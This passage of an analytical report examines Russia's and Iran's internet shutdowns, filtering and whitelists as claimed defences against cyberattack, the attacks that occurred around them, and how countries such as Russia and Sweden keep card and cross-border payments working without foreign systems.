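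Rodeheffer explains in *Russian Directive Expands Internet Control* that a committee of the digital ministry, Roskomnadzor and the Federal Security Service (FSB) decides when to use these powers. Roskomnadzor can then reroute traffic, install filters and give operators binding orders. In extreme cases, operators may temporarily route traffic around Roskomnadzor's equipment if they notify the regulator. This is a sensible precaution against faulty equipment, but it also lets operators legally bypass the filters.

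Officials deny that they plan to leave the global internet. Sergei Boyarsky, who chairs the parliamentary committee on information policy, said the decree only updated existing rules, and a Beeline representative said nothing would change for customers. Alexander Simonenko, technical director of the security company Xilant, objects that concentrating control makes the network more fragile, since engineers normally make networks resilient by spreading responsibility. As with China's firewall, an attacker who broke into the central controls could affect the whole country.

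Russia also deals with attacks more directly through GosSOPKA, its state system for detecting and countering cyberattacks. The system collects incident reports from connected organisations. Rodeheffer reports that it had 2,300 members in December 2021, added 670 in the first eight months of 2022, and has since expanded to all government services. Security specialists warn that it may not have enough qualified people to process so many reports. AI could do some of that work, but a country that is behind in AI would have weaker models for it.

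### Mobile shutdowns and whitelists

Since spring 2025 the authorities have been switching off mobile internet across much of Russia, saying that Ukrainian drones use phone networks to navigate. Russian Election Monitor's *Internet Down, Voting On* (2026) cites a count of around 2,000 shutdowns a month since mid-2025, from a project that relies largely on user reports. It also cites a separate investigation, which found that only about 40 percent of initial shutdowns coincided with drone attacks, and some took place as far away as Siberia and the Far East. Officials may have been acting as a precaution.

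To limit the disruption, the digital ministry introduced a whitelist in August 2025. It includes government sites, banks, online shops, taxi apps and Russian social networks. Peterstam notes that companies on the list must be registered in Russia, keep their equipment there and share user data with the state. Zair-Bek (2026), in *Kremlin Tests Out Its ‘Nuclear Option’ for the Internet in Russia*, points out that disguising traffic does not get it past a whitelist. A VPN can make its traffic look like ordinary web browsing, but the box will still discard it if the destination is not on the list.

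The first large trial in Moscow began in early March 2026. State portals, the railways' sites and the social network VK kept working, with some trouble, while card terminals failed and couriers stopped working. Residents went back to landlines, pagers and paper maps. The newspaper Kommersant put businesses' losses over five days at 3 to 5 billion roubles, according to Zair-Bek. Accounts of how long the trial lasted range from under a week to almost three weeks, perhaps because the cuts moved from street to street. Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026) uses the longer figure and puts the cost at up to 1 billion roubles a day, which matches the top of Kommersant's range.

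The shutdowns can also endanger people. The governor of Belgorod, a region on the Ukrainian border, warned that they could cause "needless deaths", because air-raid warnings rely on the internet.

A mobile shutdown leaves many potential hacking targets online, because banks, power companies and ministries mostly use wired connections, which often stay up. Intruders could also use services on the whitelist. If VK is on the list and still exchanges data with the outside world, malicious code on a phone in Moscow could read its instructions from an innocent-looking VK post written abroad. To prevent this, the authorities would also have to cut off foreign users from the approved services.

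### The September 2026 elections and after

The Moscow Times' *Желающим проголосовать из-за границы россиянам начали блокировать онлайн-доступ к системам ЦИК* (2026) reports that before Russia's parliamentary elections of 18–20 September 2026, people on foreign networks could hardly log in to the online voting systems. Analysts called this "reverse blocking" because it keeps foreign users away from Russian sites instead of keeping Russians away from foreign ones. On the first day of voting, the state services portal that voters needed to log in through stopped working from abroad, according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma elections begin with record online turnout* (2026).

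Of all Russia's measures, reverse blocking comes closest to a defence against foreign hackers, because it filters traffic coming from abroad. It stops simple attacks from foreign addresses, but an attacker can get round it by using a hacked computer inside Russia. RFE/RL's *Russian Authorities Claim Cyberattacks On Voting Systems In Duma Election* reports that officials said voting systems had come under cyberattack on the second day of the election. Outsiders cannot tell how serious the attacks were or whether the blocking helped. Large numbers of Moscow's electronic voting machines had also broken down on the first day, but this is not evidence of an attack.

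In November 2025 Alexei Chepa, a member of parliament, said that Russia could temporarily isolate its network if foreigners interfered in the elections. There is no public record that it did so, even after officials announced the attacks. A government may hesitate to use a measure that would also interrupt its own online voting.

Restrictions continued after the vote. A new wave of blocking hit at least ten VPN services, according to The Moscow Times' *После выборов в Думу в России началась волна блокировок VPN* (2026). Pedler (2026), in *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*, reports that the VPN provider Amnezia recorded 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October. This is far below the earlier count of 2,000 a month, so the two projects must be counting differently. Amnezia also recorded some shutdowns starting at the same time in several regions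 or across several operators, which suggests tighter central coordination. The company has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a way round the restrictions.

In late October the authorities warned of mobile restrictions in central Moscow during two international summits. The restrictions were to cover everything inside the Third Ring Road, starting at 11:30 on the first two days and 9:30 on the third, according to Meduza's *Mobile internet to be restricted in central Moscow October 27-29* (2026). Wi-Fi, phone calls and whitelisted sites were to stay available. The restrictions were much better organised than those in March, when businesses had no notice.

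The outage of 23 November affected both mobile and home connections in Moscow and St Petersburg, with complaints peaking at around eight in the morning. Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026) gives no known cause. Antipov (2026), in *«Белый список» не спас, домашний Wi-Fi тоже подводит*, reports complaints from customers of all five operators and adds that the whitelist did not help. If this was an ordinary fault, it shows that approved services can still fail when the network carrying them does.

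### Defence or censorship

Russia's government argues that hostile states could attack its network or disconnect it from outside. Epifanova doubts that they could disconnect it, because even if America altered every root server on its soil, copies of the directory elsewhere would still contain Russian names. Events since the invasion of Ukraine support her view. *The Effect of the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict from the Perspective of Internet eXchanges* (2022) found that the London exchange LINX disconnected only Rostelecom and MegaFon, and that the number of Russian routes there did not fall. At the Amsterdam exchange, the number of Russian address blocks rose by about 800.

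Most outside analysts regard the controls mainly as a tool of censorship. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, suggested that Roskomnadzor chose the three republics for the 2024 exercise because it might want to cut off messaging apps there during unrest. Epifanova adds that filtering affects ordinary users far more than specialists, who can often get round it. This undermines the security argument, because a foreign hacking team is made up of specialists and may have AI that is better at evading filters than any of them.

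Censorship and defence can overlap, because a system built for censorship could also help isolate the country in a war. *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, calls the security explanation largely a pretext, but also suggests that Moscow may want fewer digital links abroad to limit retaliation if it escalates against NATO. Russia's priorities have nevertheless given it more practice in controlling phones than in protecting power stations.

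### What the tests measured

The exercises and shutdowns are good evidence that Russia can cut most users in a region off from foreign services for a day, defeat VPNs while doing so, and keep a list of approved sites mostly working in its capital. The evidence that the country could function in isolation is weaker, because the one documented regional test lasted only about a day and still broke domestic services. The only published figures on resistance to attack are from 2019 and cover phone signalling, and they do not compare a connected network with a disconnected one.

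Successful hacks of Russian companies provide a rough check on the country's defences. In July 2025 hackers crippled the computer systems of Aeroflot, the national airline, which cancelled dozens of flights. Prosecutors confirmed the hack. The two groups that claimed responsibility, the pro-Ukrainian Silent Crow and the Belarusian Cyber Partisans, said they had been inside the network for about a year. In October 2026 hackers stole customer data from the hosting company FirstVDS, and a cyberattack forced the travel site Anywayanyday to suspend bookings, according to news briefs published alongside *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits* (Antoniuk, 2026).

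The filtering boxes had been in use for years by then, so they evidently don't keep determined intruders out in normal operation. The hacks are weaker evidence about full isolation, because Russia's foreign links were open at the time. If the Aeroflot hackers were working from abroad, cutting those links completely that year might have shut them out. There is also no count of the attacks the boxes stopped.

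A valid test would set the same attackers against comparable systems with and without foreign links. Suppose a team using the best available AI tries to stop a service at 40 connected sites and succeeds at 20, then tries at 40 isolated sites and succeeds at 8. Isolation would have reduced its success rate from 50 to 20 percent. The testers should plant a hidden program beforehand at half the sites in each group, to measure separately how well isolation works against pre-positioning. The isolated sites should also have no connected neighbours that the team could use as a relay. The exercise in the North Caucasus apparently didn't meet this condition.

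Such a test also needs enough attempts. If the team failed at all of 20 isolated sites, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence, which would mean about 140 successful attacks across 1,000 similar sites. The test should also last for weeks, with inspectors recording which services still work, because a network that keeps attackers out is of little use if its hospitals stop working in the second week.

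## Iran's wartime internet shutdowns

Iran has gone much further than Russia did in its exercises. In June 2025 and again in February 2026, while stronger enemies were attacking Iran, the government cut almost the whole population off from the global internet. Both times it cited cyberattacks as one reason. No other case comes closer to a state disconnecting itself during a digital attack. But Iran's enemies were also bombing it, and the government had already used the same measure against protesters, so it is hard to tell how much the cuts hindered hackers.

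The government could cut its foreign links without stopping every domestic service because it had spent about a decade building the National Information Network (NIN), Iran's national internet. The NIN carries Iranian banking, government portals, messaging apps, maps and search engines when those links are closed.

### June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Filterwatch's *Iran's Internet Status in the First Week of Israel's Attack* (2025) is a day-by-day account of the network. WhatsApp stopped working that morning, and on 16 June the government admitted slowing the internet, which it called a defence against cyberattacks. On 17 June a pro-Israel hacking group called Predatory Sparrow said it had attacked Bank Sepah, the state-owned bank that pays the armed forces, and deleted all its data. At 5:30 that afternoon, Iran's outgoing traffic fell by 75 percent, leaving only the domestic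 network. Some mobile connections came back at around 9 pm.

The next day the group claimed a second attack, on Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The Record's *Iran curbs internet access to ward off Israel’s cyberattacks* cites loss estimates ranging from $81.7 million to more than $90 million. The hackers made the money permanently inaccessible, evidently to destroy it rather than spend it. A second, longer shutdown began at about 4:30 pm on 18 June, and incoming traffic stayed close to zero for 21 hours.

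Officials gave several reasons. Security Affairs' *Iran confirmed it shut down internet to protect the country against cyberattacks* quotes government spokeswoman Fatemeh Mohajerani, who listed the hack of the exchange among them. She also said the enemy was controlling drones through the network, according to ThaiCERT's *Iran Shuts Down Nationwide Internet Access to Counter Cyberattacks from Israel* (2025). Bloomberg's *Iran Shuts Down Internet in Bid to Tackle Mounting Cyber Attacks* (2025) reports that the communications ministry blamed the enemy's "abuse" of the network and called the measure temporary. Two and a half hours before the second cut, Mohajerani had said the country would fall back on its domestic network only in an emergency.

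Iran's 2025 shutdown was better designed as a defence than the one it imposed during protests in 2019, which left some data centres connected to the outside world. In 2025 the government also blocked incoming traffic and the port that administrators use for remote login. China's firewall left that port open during its 74-minute block two months later.

The domestic network kept running, but badly. Filterwatch cites measurements from the afternoon of 18 June in which a reply from another computer inside Iran usually took 250 to 350 milliseconds. The delay peaked at about 800 milliseconds an hour after the cut. Cash machines and most landlines had serious problems. Google Maps failed while people were trying to drive out of the cities. Many Iranians who distrusted domestic messaging apps such as Bale began using them anyway to stay in touch with their families.

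The cut came after the banks had already been attacked. Bank Sepah and Bank Pasargad were still struggling to restore services on 29 June, according to Iran International's *Banking disruptions persist in Iran after cyberattacks target major banks* (2025). Both banks and Nobitex confirmed the attacks, but the public accounts do not explain how the hackers got in, so outsiders cannot judge whether an earlier cut would have stopped them.

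### The two shutdowns of 2026

Iran's first shutdown of 2026 began on the evening of 8 January, when the authorities cut the internet and started a violent crackdown on nationwide protests over the collapse of the currency. It had little to do with foreign hackers. NIAC (2026), an Iranian-American advocacy group, cites a human rights organisation's count of at least 7,007 dead, while the government admits to 3,117. The internet company Cloudflare (2026) measured traffic near zero for almost three weeks, apart from two brief returns, and a fuller recovery from 27 January.

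The second shutdown began on 28 February, the day the United States and Israel launched a new war. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) reports that traffic on the three main operators fell in two stages, dropping sharply at about 10:30 am and almost to zero by about 3:30 pm. Cloudflare measured total traffic more than 98 percent below the previous week's level. The changeover to the domestic network had been rough in January, but this time the network worked from the start with little disruption, evidently because the government had learned from practice.

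For weeks afterwards, connectivity stayed at about 1 percent of its pre-war level, according to NetBlocks figures in SBS News' *'An old move'* (2026). A ceasefire took effect on 8 April, but the government only began to restore access 48 days later, on 26 May. Washington Examiner's *Iran begins lifting internet blockade after historic blackout* (2026) reports that Iran had by then spent 2,093 hours, or 87 days, in what NetBlocks called near-total isolation.

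Internet access returned only partially. In the first days, the share of devices that could get online was at 86 percent of its old level, but the amount of data they exchanged was only at about 40 percent, according to Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). On 26 May, more than 90 percent of the web requests that Cloudflare saw from Iran came from Tehran. ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) reported on 5 June that connections were still very slow and many platforms were restricted. By September, access had returned to its level before the latest restrictions, according to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az.

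Iran stayed physically connected to the internet during both shutdowns of 2026. Nearly all of its ordinary internet addresses remained in the world's routing tables throughout. One Iranian carrier withdrew about 3 percent of them, but only for 26 hours. Cloudflare infers that the authorities used filters or whitelists to block traffic, so the country's protection depended on them.

### What it cost

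Communications minister Sattar Hashemi put the direct loss at $35.7 million a day. Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce gave a range of $30 to $40 million, so government and business roughly agree on the direct loss.

Estimates of the total loss vary more. NIAC cites independent economists who estimate $70 to $80 million a day, including indirect losses such as lost export contracts. Kolahi put the indirect losses alone at up to $80 million a day, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access*, which would bring the daily total to as much as $120 million. Over 87 days, the direct loss would be about $3.1 billion and the total about $6 billion to $10 billion. None of these estimates cleanly separates the effects of the shutdown from those of the bombing, inflation and the American blockade of Iran's ports.

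The losses fell heavily on people who worked online. Hashemi said about 10 million people had jobs that depended on the internet. One Tehran shopkeeper who sold through Instagram told Ameri (2026), in *Iran*, that paying to bypass the block was pointless because the customers were still offline.

### Who stayed connected

Senior officials, chosen journalists and some institutions kept full access, many of them through "white" SIM cards exempt from filtering. Mohajerani said in March that the government was connecting people who could carry its message further. Under pressure from business, the government then sold approved users a service called Internet Pro. Filterwatch reports that applicants needed a special SIM card, proof of identity and a business licence, and that the first round had only 500 places.

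Others paid smugglers and middlemen for access. For *The price of access*, Payande (2026) interviewed ten business owners, technicians and ordinary users in Iran. From the second week of the war, sellers offered settings that connected users to the global internet for 4 to 7 million rials per gigabyte, 40 to 70 times the pre-war price. Payande suspects that these connections ran through a few controlled gateways, in which case somebody with official access was probably reselling it.

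Starlink satellite terminals bypassed the filters. Bazoobandi (2026), in *Iran's Other Front*, gives unverified estimates of 50,000 to more than 100,000 smuggled terminals. Reported black-market prices range from $2,000 to more than $5,000. Using a terminal can bring two years in prison, or death if the authorities call it espionage. Some owners shared their connection with friends over the domestic network, which Filterwatch thinks could let a terminal reach up to 20 times as many people. Even at that rate, Starlink would have served only 1 to 2 million people in a country of about 90 million.

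A home server that shares a Starlink connection also connects the domestic network to the global internet, and how well it keeps outsiders out depends on how carefully an amateur has set it up. There is no public evidence that an attacker used one. The official exceptions may have been more dangerous, because white SIM cards kept the phones of senior officials, the most valuable targets for spying, connected to the global internet. In June 2025, by contrast, the government had reportedly barred officials and their bodyguards from using connected devices.

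### Attacks that came before the cut

The most consequential known operation of the 2026 war, the air strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, relied on access that Israel had gained in advance. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* says Israel could already watch feeds from Iranian security and traffic cameras when the CIA passed on a human source's report of where Khamenei would be. The attackers also disrupted phone towers near the site so that nobody could warn his bodyguards. Bazoobandi puts the collapse in internet traffic about four hours after the first strikes, so Israel had already used the cameras by then.

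American forces were conducting space and cyber operations against Iran in the same hours. Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said these operations had disrupted Iran's communications and sensors and left it unable to "see, coordinate or respond effectively", according to Nextgov/FCW's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026). He did not say which systems they had hit or how.

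Hackers also took over BadeSaba, a prayer-time app with more than 5 million downloads, and sent its users messages promising amnesty to anyone who changed sides. CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* adds that anti-government messages appeared on the front page of the state news agency. SecurityWeek mentions reports of intrusions into energy and aviation systems and of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic until it stops responding. Cutting Iran's internet links to other countries would stop a flood of traffic from abroad, but it would not stop code already planted in Iranian systems.

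### Attacks during the cuts

Several attacks succeeded while Iran was disconnected, and the clearest examples did not need the internet links. At 8 pm on 18 June 2025, three and a half hours into the second cut, hackers interrupted state television with a call to rise up. Filterwatch describes this as a hack of the broadcaster's online and satellite services. If the hackers overrode the satellite signal, closing the internet links could not have stopped them, because viewers' dishes receive that signal directly from the satellite. Hackers reportedly took over satellite broadcasts again in January 2026, the month of the protest shutdown.

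Text messages were another route for attack. On 19 June 2025 Iranians received texts with malicious links. Some claimed to come from official bodies, and others warned that soldiers' phones might explode. According to reports at the time, tapping a link could infect the phone and expose bank details. Nobody has established who sent the texts.

The most important case, an outage at two banks, is also the most doubtful. Services at Bank Sepah and Bank Melli failed from about 2 am on 10 March 2026, ten days into the blackout, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Iran's central bank had said earlier that day that both banks were working normally. The Jerusalem Post later called the failure an apparent cyberattack. If it was, the attacker disabled two of the country's largest banks while less than 1 percent of normal traffic was crossing the border, and may have used planted code, an insider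 or one of the approved connections. But no investigator has published a finding, and the outage may have been an ordinary wartime fault.

Early the next morning, a missile destroyed Bank Sepah's digital security centre while it was processing military salaries, as Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) reports. Online banking stayed down at both banks, and only card services worked. After that, outsiders could not tell how much of Sepah's disruption came from hackers.

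Iranian state media claimed that network equipment from four foreign makers, including Cisco, restarted or dropped offline during an attack on Isfahan, although the country was already disconnected. They suspected hidden code triggered by a satellite signal or a timer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran claims US exploited networking equipment backdoors during strikes*. If true, this would be a clear example of pre-positioning, but Thubron calls the claim unverified in *Iran claims US botnets or backdoors disabled routers*. A power cut would also have made the equipment restart.

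Mohammad Sarafraz, a member of the council that sets Iran's internet policy, said in May 2026 that some of the most severe cyberattacks on the country had happened during shutdowns. He probably knows of incidents that never became public. But he was arguing against the shutdown when he said this, and RFE/RL's account includes no examples.

### Attacks after reconnection

The longest banking failures came after internet access began to return. On 14 June 2026, 19 days into the restoration, the banks' coordinating council announced that a cyberattack had hit communications equipment shared by four banks, including Melli. Dawn's *Iran says limited cyberattack disrupts services at four banks, state media says* (2026) reports that the council said no customer data had been lost. Five days later, mobile and online banking were still largely down and customers were queueing at branches, according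 to IntelliNews' *Iran's four major banks face sixth day of service hacks* (2026). By then official notices no longer mentioned a cyberattack and gave technical faults as the cause.

On 23 June the Informatics Services Corporation, the state-owned company that runs Iran's national card network, reported another attack and suspended all card operations at three banks to keep the intruders from going further, according to Dawn's *Iran says card-based banking hit by cyberattack on three lenders* (2026). IntelliNews' *Iran central bank says no new disruption after banking cyberattack* (2026) mentions a further attack around the start of July on systems that were just returning to service.

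The domestic network had made this kind of attack more rewarding. NIAC's *Iran’s Banking Sector Under Sustained Cyber Pressure* (2026) points out that many banks depend on this one company, so a single intrusion can disrupt them all. A group calling itself Black Wolves claimed responsibility for the mid-June attack, but the authorities have not confirmed this or said how the intruders got in. The intruders may have entered through the reopened links or been inside since the war. A member of parliament said even replacing hardware had not fully fixed the problem.

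The timing of the attacks is weak evidence that disconnection helped protect the banks. There was one apparent cyberattack on them during the 87 days of the cut and three in the next 41 days. If the cut made no difference and each of the four attacks was equally likely to fall on any of the 128 days, the chance of at least three falling in the last 41 days would be about 10 percent, so the pattern could easily be luck. The evidence is weaker still if the three later attacks were one campaign, as their shared targets suggest, because that leaves one attack in each period.

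### The dispute over whether it worked

James Görgen, a Brazilian policy specialist, argues in CircleID's *Iran's Digital Arsenal* that Iran would have lost its payment systems and emergency communications even faster without its domestic network. The article presents no measurements and also mentions payment systems failing on the first day, but other evidence supports the claim about payments. Filterwatch found little disruption to domestic services after 28 February. In March the central bank said most transactions were still electronic, according to Fortune (2026), although it was also issuing a 10-million-rial banknote to make sure people could get cash.

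The evidence on emergency communications is weaker. Bazoobandi notes that Iran had no public system for warning people of air strikes, and that the domestic network did not serve as one. If television and telephones failed, the government planned to pass on news through mosques and FM radio.

Bazoobandi takes the opposite view, arguing that the blackout as a whole "did not limit the military capabilities of Iran’s adversaries in any meaningful way". The course of the war supports this, since the strikes continued and the leadership was dead within hours. But bombers don't need Iran's public internet, so their success is little evidence of whether the shutdown kept hackers out. CSIS thinks the blackout could have made further intrusions and propaganda from abroad less effective, but does not claim to have measured this.

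Görgen argues that a country in a blackout is better off with a domestic network than without one, while Bazoobandi argues that the blackout did not stop the war. They are mostly answering different questions, and both can be right. Neither shows whether Iran suffered fewer successful cyberattacks than it would have if it had stayed connected.

Some Iranian officials suspect that the restrictions made things worse. First Vice President Mohammad Reza Aref said in September 2026 that filtering had weakened the state's control over security by driving people to VPNs, and that Iran had felt the consequences in its recent wars. An expert interviewed by the American radio station WHMI blamed digital isolation for outdated systems and missing security tools, and trade embargoes for the widespread use of pirated software. These criticisms concern years of restrictions more than a few weeks of blackout,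 but they mean that Iran may have entered both wars with weaker defences because it had already cut itself off.

### Why the evidence is so hard to read

Bombing makes it harder to judge whether the blackout kept hackers out. Bombs can cause the same failures as a cyberattack. On 1 March 2026, several unrelated networks lost their remaining traffic at the same time, and Filterwatch thinks damage to shared cables or power supplies may have been the cause. An air force that can destroy a bank's data centre also has less need to hack it, so a period with few cyberattacks may mean that the attackers preferred missiles, not that the blackout kept them out. A rival that wanted to coerce Iran without bombing it would have tried harder to attack it online.

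The government's account of the shutdowns is unreliable because it also wanted to suppress protest. The January shutdown began when there was no foreign war, and the wartime one lasted seven weeks beyond the ceasefire. The authorities may have chosen the timing and the exceptions to control what Iranians could see and report. They let propaganda channels stay online, though a government concerned only with hackers would have had good reason to disconnect those too.

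Iranian officials denied some attacks or called them something else, and the United States and Israel have published almost nothing about their methods. The blackout also hid evidence, because outsiders could no longer test whether Iranian systems were working. *Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown* (Anonymous, Niere and colleagues, 2026) includes measurements from June 2025 only because the team was already studying Iran's censorship when the shutdown began.

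There is also no comparison case, because no similar country faced the same attackers at the same time while staying connected to the global internet. The months after reconnection are a poor substitute, because the bombing had stopped and traffic had only partly recovered. Figures on attempted intrusions at the same banks before, during and after the shutdown would be much more useful, but Iran has not published them, if it has them.

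### The known role of AI

According to Lawfare, Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly helped the American military select targets for missile strikes on 28 February. Lawfare lists the hack of the prayer app and the disruption of Iran's communications separately, and does not link either to AI. No public account attributes any of the cyber operations against Iran in 2025 or 2026 to AI. The attackers may have used AI without disclosing it, since programmers and intelligence analysts everywhere now use it, but the wars are not evidence of what a country with an AI lead can do to a disconnected one.

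The UK AI Security Institute first saw a model complete the institute's simulated takeover of a company network in April 2026, after the attack on the cameras and the March failures at the two banks. The hackers Iran faced during its blackouts therefore worked largely by hand, as far as anyone has disclosed, and the most damaging of them had finished preparing before Iran cut its connections.

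## Keeping payments working without foreign systems

Iranians could still pay by card during the internet blackouts because their banks used a card network inside the country. In many other countries, a card payment can cross the border even when the customer, the shop and the bank are all in the same town. A government that cut its foreign links without preparing for this could within minutes stop people from buying food.

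### What a card payment depends on

Suppose a customer in Gothenburg buys groceries with a Visa card from a Swedish bank. That bank is the card's *issuer*. The shop uses a payment company, the *acquirer*, to collect card payments. Visa's network carries messages between the issuer and the acquirer.

| Step | What happens | Possible foreign dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the card | The terminal checks a digital certificate on the chip, which proves that the card is genuine | The card network abroad controls the keys behind the certificate |
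| Asking for approval | The terminal sends the card details and the amount to the acquirer | The acquirer's data centre may be in another country |
| Routing | The card network forwards the request to the issuer | The network may do this on computers abroad |
| Approving | The issuer checks the account and looks for signs of fraud | The bank may rent its computing from a foreign cloud company |
| Settling | The network works out what each bank owes, and the banks pay one another | The network may do the calculation abroad |

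The first four steps take a few seconds, and if any of them fails, the shop normally has to refuse the card. Settlement can wait a day or two without shoppers noticing. A customer who pays by phone usually depends on Apple or Google as well.

### Russia's card switch

Russia began replacing the foreign part of this chain in June 2014, three months after it invaded Crimea. According to Fortune (2022), it set up a National Payment Card System (NSPK in Russian), with a central "switch" that routes payments between Russian banks. PYMNTS's *Russia’s Payments System Gets Around Mastercard, Visa Departure* reports that Visa and Mastercard had to hand over domestic payment processing to the new system. The switch had therefore been routing their domestic payments for years when the two companies left Russia in March 2022.

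Russians could still use their Visa and Mastercard cards in shops and cash machines and for transfers to other cards, as the Bank of Russia had promised in *Visa and MasterCard payment cards continue to operate as normal in Russia*. The cards stopped working abroad and in foreign online shops. According to the Bank of Russia's *All payment cards issued by Russian banks continue to operate as normal* (2022), Apple Pay and Google Pay also became unavailable, and many banks extended the expiry dates of existing cards.

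NSPK also has its own card brand, Mir. Most Russians ignored it until a 2017 law required banks to pay pensions and public salaries onto Mir cards. The number of Mir cards rose from 2 million in 2016 to 95 million in 2020, but PYMNTS notes that only a few countries accept them, mostly former Soviet states.

Russian banks have been withdrawing the old cards in stages since 2022, and in October 2025 a central bank official promised no abrupt changes (Interfax, 2025). The cards still worked in May 2026, although their security certificates were no longer active, according to www1.ru's *Cards are gone, plastic remains* (2026). A terminal that cannot verify a certificate can still request approval from the issuer, but if the network is down, it may have no safe way to tell a genuine card from a fake.

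### What SPFS and CIPS replace

A transfer abroad is harder to make without foreign systems, because most of it happens in other countries. Suppose a Swedish power company owes a South Korean manufacturer $200,000 for a transformer. The company's bank sends a payment order through SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose network carries messages, but not money, between more than 11,000 financial institutions. The order goes to a *correspondent*, a bank in New York where the Swedish bank keeps a dollar account. The correspondent takes $200,000 from that account and sends it, usually through an American clearing system, to the bank that holds dollars for the manufacturer's Korean bank. The Korean bank receives a message and credits the manufacturer.

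Russia's central bank began building its System for Transfer of Financial Messages (SPFS) in 2014. SPFS replaces foreign systems for sending payment messages, but it does not move the money. Messages are enough for a transfer between two Russian banks, since both have accounts at the central bank. Abroad, SPFS reaches only the banks that have joined it, and it cannot provide the New York accounts used for dollar payments.

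China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which opened in 2015, also settles payments, but only in yuan. Its direct participants hold accounts in the system and can exchange messages over its own lines. Other banks have to go through a direct participant, and they often send their orders to it over SWIFT. CIPS and SWIFT agreed in 2016 to connect their systems. If the transformer's price were in yuan and both banks were direct participants, CIPS could replace SWIFT and the New York accounts. If the Swedish bank had to reach CIPS through SWIFT, losing SWIFT would still stop the payment.

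India is building its own system for cross-border payment messages. The Reserve Bank of India's *Annual Report* (2026) describes a hub that Indian banks and several foreign central banks are testing in a closed group.

Systems such as SPFS and CIPS help a country that others have shut out, but they do much less for one that cuts its own foreign links, because their messages also have to cross the border. The government could keep an encrypted line open for a few banks to send only urgent payments, such as those for medicines and spare parts. That line would need strict limits on who can use it and how much they can send. In 2016 hackers broke into Bangladesh's central bank, sent payment orders over SWIFT to New York and stole $81 million. SWIFT's network was working properly, and a domestic replacement would have delivered the same orders.

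### Being cut off and being attacked

If a country processes its card payments domestically, a foreign company or government can no longer stop them by refusing service. But domestic processing can make the country more vulnerable to hackers. If every domestic payment passes through one switch, an attacker who disables the switch stops them all. Russia's experience in 2022 is strong evidence that a prepared country can survive the departure of foreign card companies, but it doesn't show whether domestic processing protects against hackers. Iran's domestic network did not prevent the attack on Bank Sepah.

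Payments are safest when terminals can use both the foreign card networks and a domestic switch. Suppose that in a serious crisis there is a 30 percent chance that the foreign networks stop serving a country and a 10 percent chance that hackers disable its domestic switch. If the two failures are independent, the chance of losing both routes is 3 percent. A government that cuts its own foreign links relies on the domestic switch alone, so the risk rises to 10 percent, or more if the attacker has better AI than these figures assume. The failures may not be independent, because both routes run through the same terminals and banks.

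Cyberattacks are already disrupting individual banks. BRED Banque Populaire, a French bank, took its online banking offline on 1 December 2026 after an AI-assisted attack that day, according to Aiyar's *Fear is the key* (2026). Tom Dechaene, who had just retired after more than ten years overseeing Belgium's banks, expected that an attack would sooner or later put a European bank out of action for days, according to The Brussels Times' *Keep cash at home in case of cyberattacks*.

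Few countries have a fallback if the whole payment system fails. In a survey of 25 central banks, 92 percent said that offline ways to pay were unavailable or limited (Tronco 2026, *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*). *Centrální banky se bojí kyberútoků na platební systémy* (Chlup), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than 70 percent consider a 24-hour outage a critical or significant threat.

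### Sweden's offline cards

Sweden has one of the more complete fallbacks, partly because Swedes use so little cash. In October 2025 the Riksbank, its central bank, agreed with banks, card networks and shops that people should be able to buy food, medicine and fuel by card during a communications failure of up to seven days. The arrangement took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers most Visa and Mastercard cards held by adult customers of seven issuers, according to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026).

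The terminal always tries to reach the issuer first. If it can't, the customer inserts the card and enters the PIN, and the chip approves the purchase by itself. The terminal stores the payment and sends it to the acquirer once the connection returns, as the Riksbank's *Offline payments* explains. The acquirer then pays the shop, and the issuer takes the money from the customer's account. Contactless payments don't work offline, so a customer who always pays by phone needs to have the card and remember the PIN.

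The chip can't check the account balance, so two limits contain the risk that customers spend money they don't have. The Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) sets out a limit of at least 2,000 kronor (about €185) per purchase, and the issuer bears the loss up to that limit if the customer can't pay. The chip also keeps a running total of offline purchases and stops approving them at a cap, which should be at least the cost of a household's essentials for one week. The total resets only when the card next gets an online approval.

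Suppose the cap on offline card spending is 3,000 kronor. A customer who spends 1,800 on Monday and 1,200 on Thursday can buy nothing more with that card until the network returns, however much is in the account. If 5 million people used up the cap and the banks never recovered 2 percent of the money, the loss would be 300 million kronor, which is modest for letting those people buy food for a week. Theft would add to the loss, because a bank can't block a stolen card at a terminal it can't reach, although the thief would also need the PIN.

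Shops don't receive the money until the connection returns. A supermarket that sells goods worth 500,000 kronor a day would be waiting for 3.5 million after a week, and would still have to pay its suppliers and staff. The terminals would hold its only record of many of those sales. Under the agreement, shops should have enough storage for seven days, so in a longer outage they could run out of storage as customers reach their caps.

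Offline cards protect against a loss of communications much better than against tampering. The Swedish agreement includes only four acquirers, so an attacker who inserted malicious code into one acquirer's terminal software could disable tills across the country. The issuers' account records also have to survive, or the stored payments cannot be settled.

Iceland introduced a similar scheme on the same day as Sweden, with a cap of 50,000 krónur (about €350) per card unless the issuer sets a higher one. According to RegAlert's *Offline card payments* (2026), people with older cards must first make a purchase with their PIN to activate offline payments. Those who have only ever tapped their cards may not learn this until an outage.

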